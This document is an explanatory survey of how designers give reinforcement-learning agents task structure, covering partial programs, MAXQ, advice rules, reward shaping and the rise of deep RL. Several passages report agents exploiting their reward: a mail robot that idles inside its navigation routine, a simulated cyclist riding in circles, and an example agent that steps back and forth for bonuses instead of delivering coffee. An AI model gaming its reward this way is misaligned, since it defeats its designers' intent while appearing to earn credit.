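# Task structure written by designers for learning agents, from partial programs to reward machines and language-model plans

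## Kinds of structure a designer can give a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the simplest form, the agent starts with no knowledge of its task. It observes a state, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior. The designer usually knows much more, for example that a robot has to fetch coffee before delivering it, or that a taxi has to pick up its passenger before driving to the destination. Task structure is knowledge that a designer gives the agent, instead of leaving it to learn, about how a task breaks into parts, in what order and under what conditions.

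Since the 1990s, researchers have written task structure as programs with gaps, rules of advice, lists of subtask names, rewards in the form of finite-state machines, policies in small languages, and plans. Interest faded after 2013, when neural networks began to learn hard tasks from reward alone, and revived once language models could write the structure themselves. Written structure can reduce the experience an agent needs to learn (improving its sample efficiency), make the agent easier to understand, and keep its behaviour within limits. It also takes work from a designer and sometimes rules out the best behaviour.

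### Learning from reward alone

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example that suits every form of structure. An agent moves north, south, east or west on an office floor laid out as a grid. It picks up coffee by entering the square with the coffee machine and delivers it by entering the office. Some squares hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee without breaking a decoration, and breaking one ends the attempt with no reward.

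The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The coffee task meets that condition only if the state includes both the agent's square and whether it is holding coffee. Otherwise the reward for entering the office would depend on where the agent had been.

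A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so shorter routes score better.

One family of methods estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Q-learning keeps a table of these Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

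Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. If α = 0.5 and every table entry starts at zero, the first successful delivery raises only the entry for the last move into the office, to 0.5. The next time the agent passes that way, the entry one square earlier rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The effect of the reward spreads backward along the path by about one square per attempt. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), Dietterich attributes the slow learning of "flat" methods, which treat the task as one undivided search, to these long backward paths.

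Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy π directly. In the form that Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, start from, the direction of change is

∇J = Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · (qᵢ − c(sᵢ))

where qᵢ is the return that followed step i and c(sᵢ) is a baseline, an estimate of the usual return from that state. Actions that led to more than the usual return become more likely.

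If every estimate starts at zero, neither rule changes any of them until the agent receives its first reward, because the bracket in each formula is also zero. This is the problem of sparse reward, and it worsens quickly with the number of stages. Andreas and colleagues report that an agent that starts by acting at random essentially never finds the reward on tasks of four or five high-level steps, such as a crafting game in which it has to gather materials and combine them in order.

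### Options

The smallest addition to this setup is an action that lasts several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a subpolicy with a set of states where it may start and a probability of stopping in each state. On the office floor, "go to the coffee machine" could start on any square, follow the shortest path around the decorations, and stop at the machine. Adding a fixed set of options to an MDP makes it a semi-Markov decision process, which is an MDP whose actions may take several steps. Q-learning needs little change. After an option that ran for k steps, the update uses the reward collected along the way and discounts the value of the state where the option stopped by γᵏ.

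Sutton and colleagues tried this on a grid of four rooms, with eight hand-written options that each led to a doorway. When the goal lay in a doorway, a planner using only the options had a complete and optimal policy after two sweeps through the states, because values spread room by room rather than square by square. In the learning experiments, agents with options reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only the doorway options did worse in the long run than one with only single steps, because it could reach the goal only by chance on its way between doorways. Giving the agent both options and single steps removed this problem but reduced the speed-up.

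### Machines, programs and task graphs

For an option in this simple form, the designer has to supply a finished subpolicy, which is often the hard part to write. Three systems from the same years required less from the designer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1998), Parr and Russell let the designer sketch behaviour as hierarchical abstract machines, which are finite-state machines that call one another. A machine has four kinds of state. An action state acts in the environment, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, a stop state returns control to the caller, and a choice state leaves the next step for the agent to learn. Learning happens only at the choice states, where the agent adds up the discounted reward since the last choice and makes an ordinary Q-learning update. In a maze of about 3,600 states, the machines picked a corridor direction, then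 one of four ways round an obstacle, then the single moves. With the machines, the agent took 270,000 iterations to reach a level that plain Q-learning took 9,000,000 to reach, and plain Q-learning had still not fully caught up after 20,000,000. Parr and Russell attribute the gain to the knowledge in the machines, so the 33-fold speedup reflects a detailed description of corridors and obstacles in a maze the designers understood.

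That description used 37 machines, according to *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000), which reduced the number to seven by adding parameters, interrupts and memory variables. For a robot that delivers mail, patrols, recharges and cleans its lens, nine of the new machines did the work of 63 older ones. The agent had to learn 15,800 Q-values, compared with 307,200 for flat Q-learning. An equivalent set of the older machines would have given the same reduction, so the richer language saved the designer's time but not the agent's. Andre and Russell then developed the idea into ALisp, which *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2002) describes as essentially the programming language Lisp with added statements that leave choices open. An agent program of this kind is a partial program, and reinforcement learning fills in the gaps.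 *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, 2005) extended ALisp to several threads, for agents that control several bodies at once.

The mail robot's program had it patrol four locations until mail arrived, but it could get more reward by waiting in the mail room. The robot unexpectedly learned to do this by using the choices left open inside the navigation routine to stay put, whatever destination the routine had received. When Andre and Russell changed the routine to prevent this, the robot went to its assigned destinations again and received less reward. A designer can limit a routine's behaviour only by removing choices, so naming a routine "navigation" does not ensure that the robot will navigate.

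MAXQ, Dietterich's system, asks for no description of behaviour. The designer draws a task graph whose nodes are subtasks, and specifies for each subtask when it is over, which smaller subtasks or actions it may call, and optionally a pseudo-reward that ranks the states in which it can end. The learner works out a policy for every node. Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, where the root task calls Get and Put, and both call Navigate. The value of calling child a within subtask i then splits in two:

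Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward the child collects while it runs, and C, the completion function, is the reward from when the child finishes to the end of subtask i. Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi, each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 20. The value of the situation is then −1 for the step north, 0 to finish navigating, −1 for the pickup, and 12 for the rest (20 for the delivery minus 8 for eight more actions), which adds up to 10. Splitting the value this way saves memory because each part depends on only a few facts. For example, the steps toward the passenger don't depend on the passenger's destination, so the table for Get can leave it out. With all such omissions, the taxi task needs 632 stored values, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning.

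Stopping conditions are easy to get wrong, however. In a two-room maze that Dietterich describes, a natural-looking condition makes the robot shuttle between the rooms forever. The second subtask ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, and from most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot leaves.

### The coffee task as a partial program

Suppose the floor has two coffee machines. In Python-like notation, a partial program for the task takes ten lines:

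```
def deliver_coffee():
    machine = choose(coffee_machines)    # open choice 1
    go_to(machine)                       # arriving picks up the coffee
    go_to(office)                        # arriving hands it over
def go_to(target):
    while position() != target:
        moves = [north, south, east, west]
        safe = [m for m in moves if not breaks_decoration(m)]
        step = choose(safe)              # open choice 2
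        move(step)
```

The program fixes the order of the errand and prevents the agent from stepping onto decorations, provided that the detector works and each move goes where intended. The agent still has to learn which machine to use and which way to step from each square toward the current target. Marthi, Russell and Andre, in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (2006), call a full set of such answers a completion. It assigns a choice to every joint state, which combines the state of the office with the program's current line and the contents of its variables. The variables matter because they can hold the agent's current destination. Russell, in the 2013 talk *Life*, points out that "navigating to this square" is a fact about the program and not about the world, and that without it an agent cannot express even the obvious rule of moving closer to the destination.

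On a floor of 100 squares, flat Q-learning needs 800 values (100 squares, with or without coffee, four moves). The program needs up to 1,200 for its steps alone, because it has three possible targets, so it saves no memory on a task this small. It does make exploration easier, because every run that finishes ends in a delivery and earns the reward, even if the agent steps at random. The program saves memory when the state includes more facts. Each added yes-or-no fact, such as whether mail is waiting, doubles the flat table, so four of them bring it to 12,800 values. The step values need not depend on any of the four, so there are still at most 1,200 of them.

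The designer can also decide how much of the behavior to leave for the agent to learn. A program that just loops over a choice among the four moves is equivalent to the original MDP, while one with no `choose` is ordinary software and has nothing for the agent to learn.

### The best policy for the hierarchy and the best policy for each subtask

Once a designer has fixed a hierarchy, a policy can be optimal in two senses. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more total reward. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it, regardless of the effect on the task above.

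The recursively and hierarchically optimal policies for the coffee errand differ if the choice of machine moves into a subtask, "get coffee", which ends as soon as the agent holds a cup. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. Machine A is two steps from the start and nine from the office, while machine B is four steps from the start and three from the office. The recursively optimal policy goes to A because that finishes the subtask sooner, and the whole errand takes eleven steps. The hierarchically optimal policy goes to B, and the errand takes seven. In the ten-line program, the two policies are the same because the routine that chooses the machine also includes the walk to the office.

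Marthi and colleagues explain the gap by dividing a Q-value into three parts: the reward during the chosen action, the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and the reward after it ends. For machine A these are −2, 0 and −9, and for machine B they are −4, 0 and −3. MAXQ adds only the first two parts and so chooses A, while ALisp adds all three and chooses B. A MAXQ designer can correct this choice by hand with pseudo-rewards of −9 and −3 at the two machines, but must already have solved the second half of the task to know those numbers.

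Dietterich accepted the weaker guarantee on purpose, because a subtask that ignores its caller can serve many callers, and its table can omit everything that concerns only them. The third part of the Q-value covers all future reward, so it tends to depend on nearly every fact about the world and is slow to learn. The loss in performance from the weaker guarantee varies with the task. In a taxi world of 15,552 states, Marthi and colleagues found that the recursively optimal learner ended only slightly below the best policy. It too often took generous passengers to remote places, because the subtask ignored where the taxi would be afterwards.

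### Where structure can enter a learner

All these systems need a person who can write the hierarchy. Dietterich hoped that later research would automate most of that work, but in 2013 Russell was still asking where the programs would come from. Andreas and colleagues also object that the machines and ALisp learn one Q-function for all subtasks and contexts, which requires very strong assumptions about the reward and the state representation. In their experiments, such methods did worse where those assumptions failed. Other researchers have put the designer's knowledge into different parts of the learner, with different demands on the designer.

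| Where structure enters | What the designer writes | What is left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Options, abstract machines or a partial program | The open choices |
| Value function | A MAXQ task graph, or advice rules that favour some actions over others | The values, and from them the policy |
| Subtask names | A policy sketch, such as "get coffee, go to office", with no definitions | What each name means in practice |
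| Reward | A reward machine, which tracks progress through the task and sets the reward | The whole policy |
| Policy language | A small programming language in which every policy must be written | Which program to use |
| Plan | A task network that breaks tasks into executable steps, or a plan from a language model | The skills behind the steps, or nothing |

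## Advice written as rules and added to the learner

A partial program limits the actions an agent can choose. Advice is weaker because a rule only recommends an action in certain situations, and the agent can drop the rule if experience shows that another action earns more reward. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, trace the idea to John McCarthy, who in 1959 described an "Advice Taker" that could learn by being told. Later researchers divided advice-taking into five steps: the system receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, turns that into a form it can use, adds it to what it already knows, and judges its value. Reinforcement learning suits the fifth step because the agent can judge a rule by the reward that follows.

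### Rules compiled into a neural network

*Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) describes a Q-learner that accepts advice while it trains. A neural network replaces the table of Q-values, taking a description of the current state as input and producing an estimated value for each action. A person watches the agent and can write instructions at any time in a small programming language with if-then rules, sequences of actions and loops. A compiler turns the instructions into new units in the network, using a technique from *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) for combining written knowledge of a subject with learning from examples.

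The test was a video game in which the agent moves, pushes obstacles, collects rewards and deals with enemies. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1994 paper, gives a sample rule, which in plain English is:

```
IF    an enemy is near and to the west
AND   an obstacle is near and to the north
THEN  move east, then move north
```

Suppose the network already has a unit for each of the rule's two conditions, which outputs 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. The compiler adds a unit A that should be active only when both are true. With a weight of 4 on each link and a bias of −6 (numbers chosen for illustration), A receives 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 when both conditions hold, and the usual squashing function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns this into 0.88. If only one condition holds, A receives −2 and outputs 0.12. A link of weight 1 from A to the output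 for "move east" then raises the Q-value of that action by 0.88 when both of the rule's conditions hold.

The second move needs memory, so a unit B takes two inputs from the previous time step: whether A was active and whether the agent moved east. When both are true, B raises the value of "move north". Loops also use memory. In another sample instruction, a surrounded agent keeps pushing east and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded. The units for this instruction record which step of the loop the agent just finished and restart the loop while the conditions hold.

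Once the rule is in the network, it consists only of weights, which every later Q-learning update can change. If moving east in this situation keeps turning out badly, the updates shrink the weight on the link from A until the rule has no effect. The new units also have links to the other inputs, so learning can refine the rule, for example by weakening it when there is a second enemy to the east.

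In the main experiment, agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. The agents without advice trained for all 3,000. Nandivada gives these averages:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
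| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminate enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice raised the total reward, by 30% to 52%. Agents with advice on eliminating enemies captured the most enemies, and agents with advice on being surrounded survived longest, so the rules did affect the behavior they described. The two sets about ordinary movement still earned the most reward. Maclin and Shavlik also tried giving the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and the agents converged to about the same reward each time. A longer article, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), added that a second piece of advice can bring further gains and that their method outperformed a naive way of using advice.

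### A fixed bonus for the advised action

*Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) keeps advice outside the learner's network, in a separate unit that adds 2.0 to an action's value when a rule recommends it and subtracts 2.0 when a rule warns against it. The learner can cancel a bad rule by learning a value 2.0 lower for the action it recommends.

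They tested this in KeepAway, a small game in the RoboCup soccer simulator. Three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two "takers" on a 20-by-20-meter field, and earn reward for every time step they keep it. One rule told the player with the ball to hold it if no opponent was within 8 meters. Over five runs, teams with this rule consistently kept the ball longer than teams without it but, to the researchers' surprise, did not learn faster.

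The same project tried to let people give advice in ordinary English. Its learned translator produced a completely correct formal rule for about a third of new sentences and a mostly correct one for most of the others.

### Advice as a soft constraint

Maclin, Shavlik, Torrey and colleagues later replaced the neural network with knowledge-based kernel regression, a method that weighs advice against data in a single optimization problem. (The soccer version uses no kernel, despite the name.) Each action's Q-value is a weighted sum of features such as distances and angles, Q(x) = w·x + b. As Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, explain, a piece of advice has the form

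Bx ≤ d ⇒ Qₚ(x) − Qₙ(x) ≥ β

The preferred action p should be worth at least β more than action n in every state whose features x satisfy Bx ≤ d. For example, if the advice is to shoot rather than move ahead within 10 units of the goal, B picks out the distance feature, d is 10, and β is a small positive number such as 0.1. The person writing the rule only has to rank the two actions and doesn't need to know their Q-values.

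The rule covers infinitely many states, but because the Q-values are linear, a few constraints on the weights are enough. If distance is the only feature, the advantage of shooting over moving ahead is a straight line. The rule holds everywhere within 10 units if the line is at least 0.1 at a distance of 10 and does not rise with distance. With more features, the same reasoning gives a constraint on each weight and one on the offsets. The learner may violate these constraints at a price. After every 25 games it chooses the weights that minimize

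ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit

ModelSize is the sum of the absolute weights, DataMisfit is the total error on the values estimated from play, and AdviceMisfit is the total violation of the advice constraints. C and μ set how much the two misfits matter, and μ shrinks during training.

Suppose the agent estimates from its games that shooting from 10 units has an advantage of only 0.04, which is 0.06 less than the rule requires. *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, 2006) multiplies such a shortfall by a penalty weight that starts at 100 and halves every 1,000 games. Ignoring the rule therefore adds a penalty of 100 × 0.06 = 6 at the start, but only about 0.19 after 5,000 games.

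The main test was BreakAway, in which three attackers have ten seconds to score against a defender and a goalkeeper, and earn reward only for a goal. Random play scores in about 1% of games. Without advice, the learner reached about 50% after some 2,000 games. Torrey and colleagues gave the learner one rule: shoot at a part of the goal if it is less than 10 units away and the goalkeeper is more than 40 degrees to the side of the shot. With the rule, the learner scored significantly more often until about game 1,750, after which both versions leveled off at about the same rate.

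### Rules learned in one game and used in another

An agent can also get advice from its own experience of a different task. In *Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues first trained players in a version of KeepAway with four keepers and three takers. They then collected good examples of passing, in which a teammate caught the ball and the pass had a Q-value at least 5% higher than any other action. They used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that separate good examples from bad ones, to turn these examples into a rule for passing. The rule was roughly to pass when an opponent is within 7 units, the teammate is more than 14 units away, and no opponent blocks the pass.

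A person then supplied a mapping that matched keepers to attackers and takers to the defender, and the system used it to rewrite the rule as advice for BreakAway. The person could also add rules for what was new in BreakAway, such as preferring passes toward the goal and shooting from close range. The transferred rule alone raised the scoring rate for the first 2,500 games. With the added rules, the rate was higher at nearly every point in 5,000 games of training, and the two kinds of advice together worked better than either alone.

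Torrey and colleagues also extracted a whole strategy from a smaller version of BreakAway, as a finite-state machine with rules for moving between steps such as "move ahead", "pass" and "shoot". The agent followed this machine for its first 100 games and then switched to ordinary learning. It improved faster at the start than agents that received the knowledge as advice, but its advantage over ordinary learning ended after about 1,000 games, while the advantage from advice from the same source ended after about 1,500. Following a strategy directly is also riskier than taking advice when the two games differ more than the designer expected.

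### What happens when the advice is bad

To test bad advice, Torrey and colleagues reversed the inequalities in the human-written rules. Under the reversed rules, players were supposed to pass backward, shoot from far away at a narrow angle, and keep moving when close to the goal. When the learner received only these rules, it performed worse at first, but it soon ignored them and its scoring rate recovered completely. When it also received the rule transferred from KeepAway, the bad advice reduced the benefit of the transfer but did not make the learner worse than one with no advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues cite a similar finding from Maclin's 1995 dissertation, that agents recover reasonably quickly from poor advice.

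These mistakes were easy to detect because a long shot at a narrow angle usually fails at once. When a rule recommends an action only slightly worse than the best one, the learner gets much weaker evidence against the rule. In kernel regression, such a rule still loses influence eventually, but so do good rules, because μ shrinks whether or not the rule is right.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

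A designer can also give advice by adding rewards for progress, which is called shaping. A poorly chosen bonus can teach the agent the wrong behavior. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

The same thing can happen on the office floor. An agent holding coffee is two steps from the office, delivery earns 1 and ends the attempt, and γ is 0.9. The designer adds 0.5 for every step toward the office. Walking straight there earns 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.85. But the agent can step forward and back forever, collecting a bonus every second step. That earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63, so the best policy is never to deliver the coffee.

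Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses how promising it is, and adds the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and the step back costs about as much. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted extra reward along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

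[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the last term vanishes, which happens when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, or when every state that ends an attempt has potential zero. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

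In the coffee example, let the potential be −0.5 times the distance to the office, so it is −1 two steps away and −0.5 one step away. The agent earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.55 for stepping forward from the first square and 0.9 × (−1) + 0.5 = −0.4 for stepping back.

| Behavior | Original reward | Bonus for each step forward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the coffee | 0.9 | 1.85 | 1.9 |
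| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 2.63 | 1.0 |

The potential adds exactly 1 to both, so delivery is still better by 0.9.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that if a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works adds a reward without this form, the addition will change the best policy in some task. The theorem does not cover learning speed, and a misleading potential can make the agent take much longer to find the best policy even though that policy stays the same. The best potential is the true value of each state, because the agent can then choose well by looking one step ahead, but a designer who knew those values would not need the agent to learn. Potentials usually come from rough estimates such as distance, or from a reward machine that tracks how much of the task is complete.

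### Potentials for actions

A potential over states cannot directly express "in this situation, prefer north to east". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a) for each pair of state and action. In their "look-ahead" version, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The same cancellation leaves −Φ(s, a), so the learned value of each action is its true value minus its potential. This shift differs between actions, so the agent can no longer simply pick the action with the highest learned value. It has to add the potential back and choose the action with the largest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

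Suppose east is worth 0.6 and north 0.5, but the designer wrongly favors north with a potential of 0.3. At the start all learned values are zero, so the agent compares 0 with 0.3 and tries north. With enough experience, the learned values approach 0.6 for east and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for north. The agent then adds the potentials back, gets 0.6 and 0.5, and goes east.

For a learner that stores its values in a table, this is equivalent to filling the table with the potentials before training starts and then learning as usual. The fixed bonus of 2.0 in KeepAway works on the same principle, in that the advice determines what the agent tries first and experience then replaces it.

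### Advice the agent may outgrow and programs it must obey

The partial program for the coffee errand prevents the agent from choosing any move onto a decoration. A designer could instead express this knowledge as advice by giving those moves a low initial value. The agent behaves the same either way while breaking a decoration ends the attempt without reward, but not if the reward changes. Suppose breaking one now carries a penalty of only 0.05 and lets the agent deliver on the fifth step instead of the seventh. The shortcut is worth at least 0.9⁴ − 0.05, or about 0.61, while the detour is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. An agent with the advice will eventually learn to take the shortcut, but an agent with the program will keep taking the detour because the shortcut isn't among its choices.

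Whether advice or a program is preferable depends on whether the designer trusts the rules or the reward more. If the rules are guesses and the reward captures everything that matters, advice is safer because the agent can correct the guesses. A program would force the agent to follow them, which can hurt performance, as it did when Andre and Russell forced their mail robot to keep visiting its assigned locations. If the reward leaves something out, such as the value of the decorations, advice offers no lasting protection. Neither does potential-based shaping, which is designed to leave the best policy under the reward unchanged.

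A designer can use both in one agent. In the coffee program, the list of safe moves can stay fixed while a potential guides the choice among them. The potential can also depend on whether the agent is heading for the coffee machine or the office, because the program's current target is part of the joint state from which the agent learns.

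## Why deep reinforcement learning without written hierarchies took over after 2013

The programs, task graphs and advice rules of the 1990s and 2000s all needed a designer who had studied the task. In December 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to play seven Atari 2600 video games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. This approach, called end-to-end learning, uses reward to train one network to turn observations into actions, without a designer writing down how the task breaks into parts. Over the next few years it became the standard approach to hard problems in reinforcement learning.

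The usual explanations are that a single deep reinforcement learner could handle many tasks, work from raw images, and keep improving with more computation, and that no written program limited how good it could become. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and some of the best-known systems contained a good deal of hand-written knowledge.

### One design for many games

DeepMind's learner, the deep Q-network (DQN), is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The network takes the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the squared error

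(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

where θ⁻ is an earlier copy of the weights. Successive frames look nearly alike, which can make training unstable, so DQN stores its most recent million frames and learns from random samples of them.

Mnih and colleagues used the same network, learning rule and settings for all seven games, with one exception. The agent normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders the blinking lasers then became invisible, so there it chose on every third. During training they also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, which let games with very different scores share a learning rate. The average scores were:

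| Game | Random play | Best linear learner with hand-made features | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

In 2015 DeepMind extended the test to 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on over half. Results varied widely between games. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN's mean score over 57 games was 228% of human performance, but its median was 79%. The mean was higher because a few very high scores pulled it up.

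With written hierarchies, designers would have had to write a new task graph or program for every game, and Parr and Russell had already needed 37 machines for a single maze. DQN saved that labor, although each game still needed its own training run. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

Generality soon became a condition of the Atari benchmark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the goal as having one algorithm, with fixed settings, learn each game from the screen alone. A task graph written for one game would have broken that rule however well it worked. The Atari results therefore show that agents could learn many games without written hierarchies, but not that agents with them would have done worse.

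### Pixels without named objects

In Dietterich's taxi task, the subtask of fetching the passenger ends when the passenger is in the taxi, which a state variable records directly. DQN's input from an Atari game is 28,224 brightness values, with no variable for objects such as a key or a ladder. A designer would have to build a detector for such objects before writing even a subtask's stopping condition.

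Earlier Atari agents depended on this kind of work. The hand-made features in the table above subtracted the background and treated each of the console's 128 colors separately, which comes close to labeling the objects because many of the games draw each type of object in its own color. Another method evolved its agents and used a hand-engineered object detector. Mnih and colleagues found that DQN's average score beat that method's best score on every game but Space Invaders, so on these games learned perception took the designer less work and usually led to better scores.

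This explanation works for Atari but not for the other famous successes. A Go position is already a list of stones. OpenAI Five, which plays the team battle game Dota 2, reads about 16,000 values, such as positions and health, directly from the game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided pixels partly because drawing every frame would have required many times more computation. They had the named variables that a written hierarchy needs but still left most of the strategy to the network.

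### More computation and less human knowledge

Go offers the clearest case of a system that improved when its designers removed human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated a world champion in 2016, learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with only the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion. David Silver, who led the project, argues in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* that the result shows algorithms matter much more than data or computation, although the three-day run included 4.9 million games of self-play.

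OpenAI Five depended more obviously on scale. Berner and colleagues trained a network of 159 million parameters for 180 days, on batches of about two million frames every two seconds. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games that opponents abandoned. A match takes about 20,000 decisions, and the agent has no separate level that chooses subtasks. In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players of the strategy game StarCraft II.

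A month before the Dota match, Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of options, named this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation write their own knowledge into their systems. This helps in the short term, but more general methods overtake those systems once more computation is available. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

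The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He objects that human knowledge has only moved elsewhere, such as into the design of the network, the training data and the training procedure. For example, designers of convolutional networks, the kind DQN uses, build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in an image. Brooks also argues that researchers should count the whole cost of a method, including electricity and computation that only large companies can afford.

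Both arguments concern human knowledge in general. AlphaGo had no written hierarchy, so AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over it is evidence against imitating experts and only indirectly against written task structure. Brooks's point is easier to test, because Berner and colleagues list the hand-written parts of OpenAI Five.

### What designers still wrote by hand

OpenAI Five learned from a table of rewards that team members wrote at the start, based on their familiarity with the game. The table gave 5 points for winning and 2.25 for destroying an outer tower, and took away 1 point for a hero's death and 0.15 per second for standing in the wrong part of the map. Berner and colleagues modeled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. They also tried a smaller run that rewarded only winning and losing. This run reached 155 on a skill scale where random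 play rates 0, a scripted player about 100 and the final OpenAI Five 254, but it needed far more experience than a run with the full table. Nobody tested whether the agent could have beaten the champions without the full table.

Other hand-written code made decisions during the game. Filters removed actions that were impossible at that moment. Scripts chose which items to buy, which to keep at hand and which abilities to improve. A state machine controlled the courier that carries items to the heroes.

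In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games. During reinforcement learning, they then rewarded it for following build orders (lists of what to construct and in what sequence) from those games. AlphaStar therefore learned partly from human plans, although the researchers extracted them from recordings rather than writing them.

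Berner and colleagues believed their scripts limited the agent. They write that moving each action from a script to the network raised the agent's potential skill, but took engineering work and added risk. Sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use a new action, and never found the few situations where it helped. They kept the remaining scripts because the agent was already better than the best humans, so it is unknown how much, if at all, those scripts limited it. The direct evidence that written structure limits performance comes from small tasks, such as Sutton's four rooms with only doorway options.

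### Montezuma's Revenge

DQN scored 0 on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer moves through rooms of traps. The first reward is 100 points for a key, which the player reaches by climbing down ladders and crossing the room past a moving skull. Opening a door with the key earns another 300 points. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes DQN's score to sparse reward, since the agent never reached a rewarding state while exploring.

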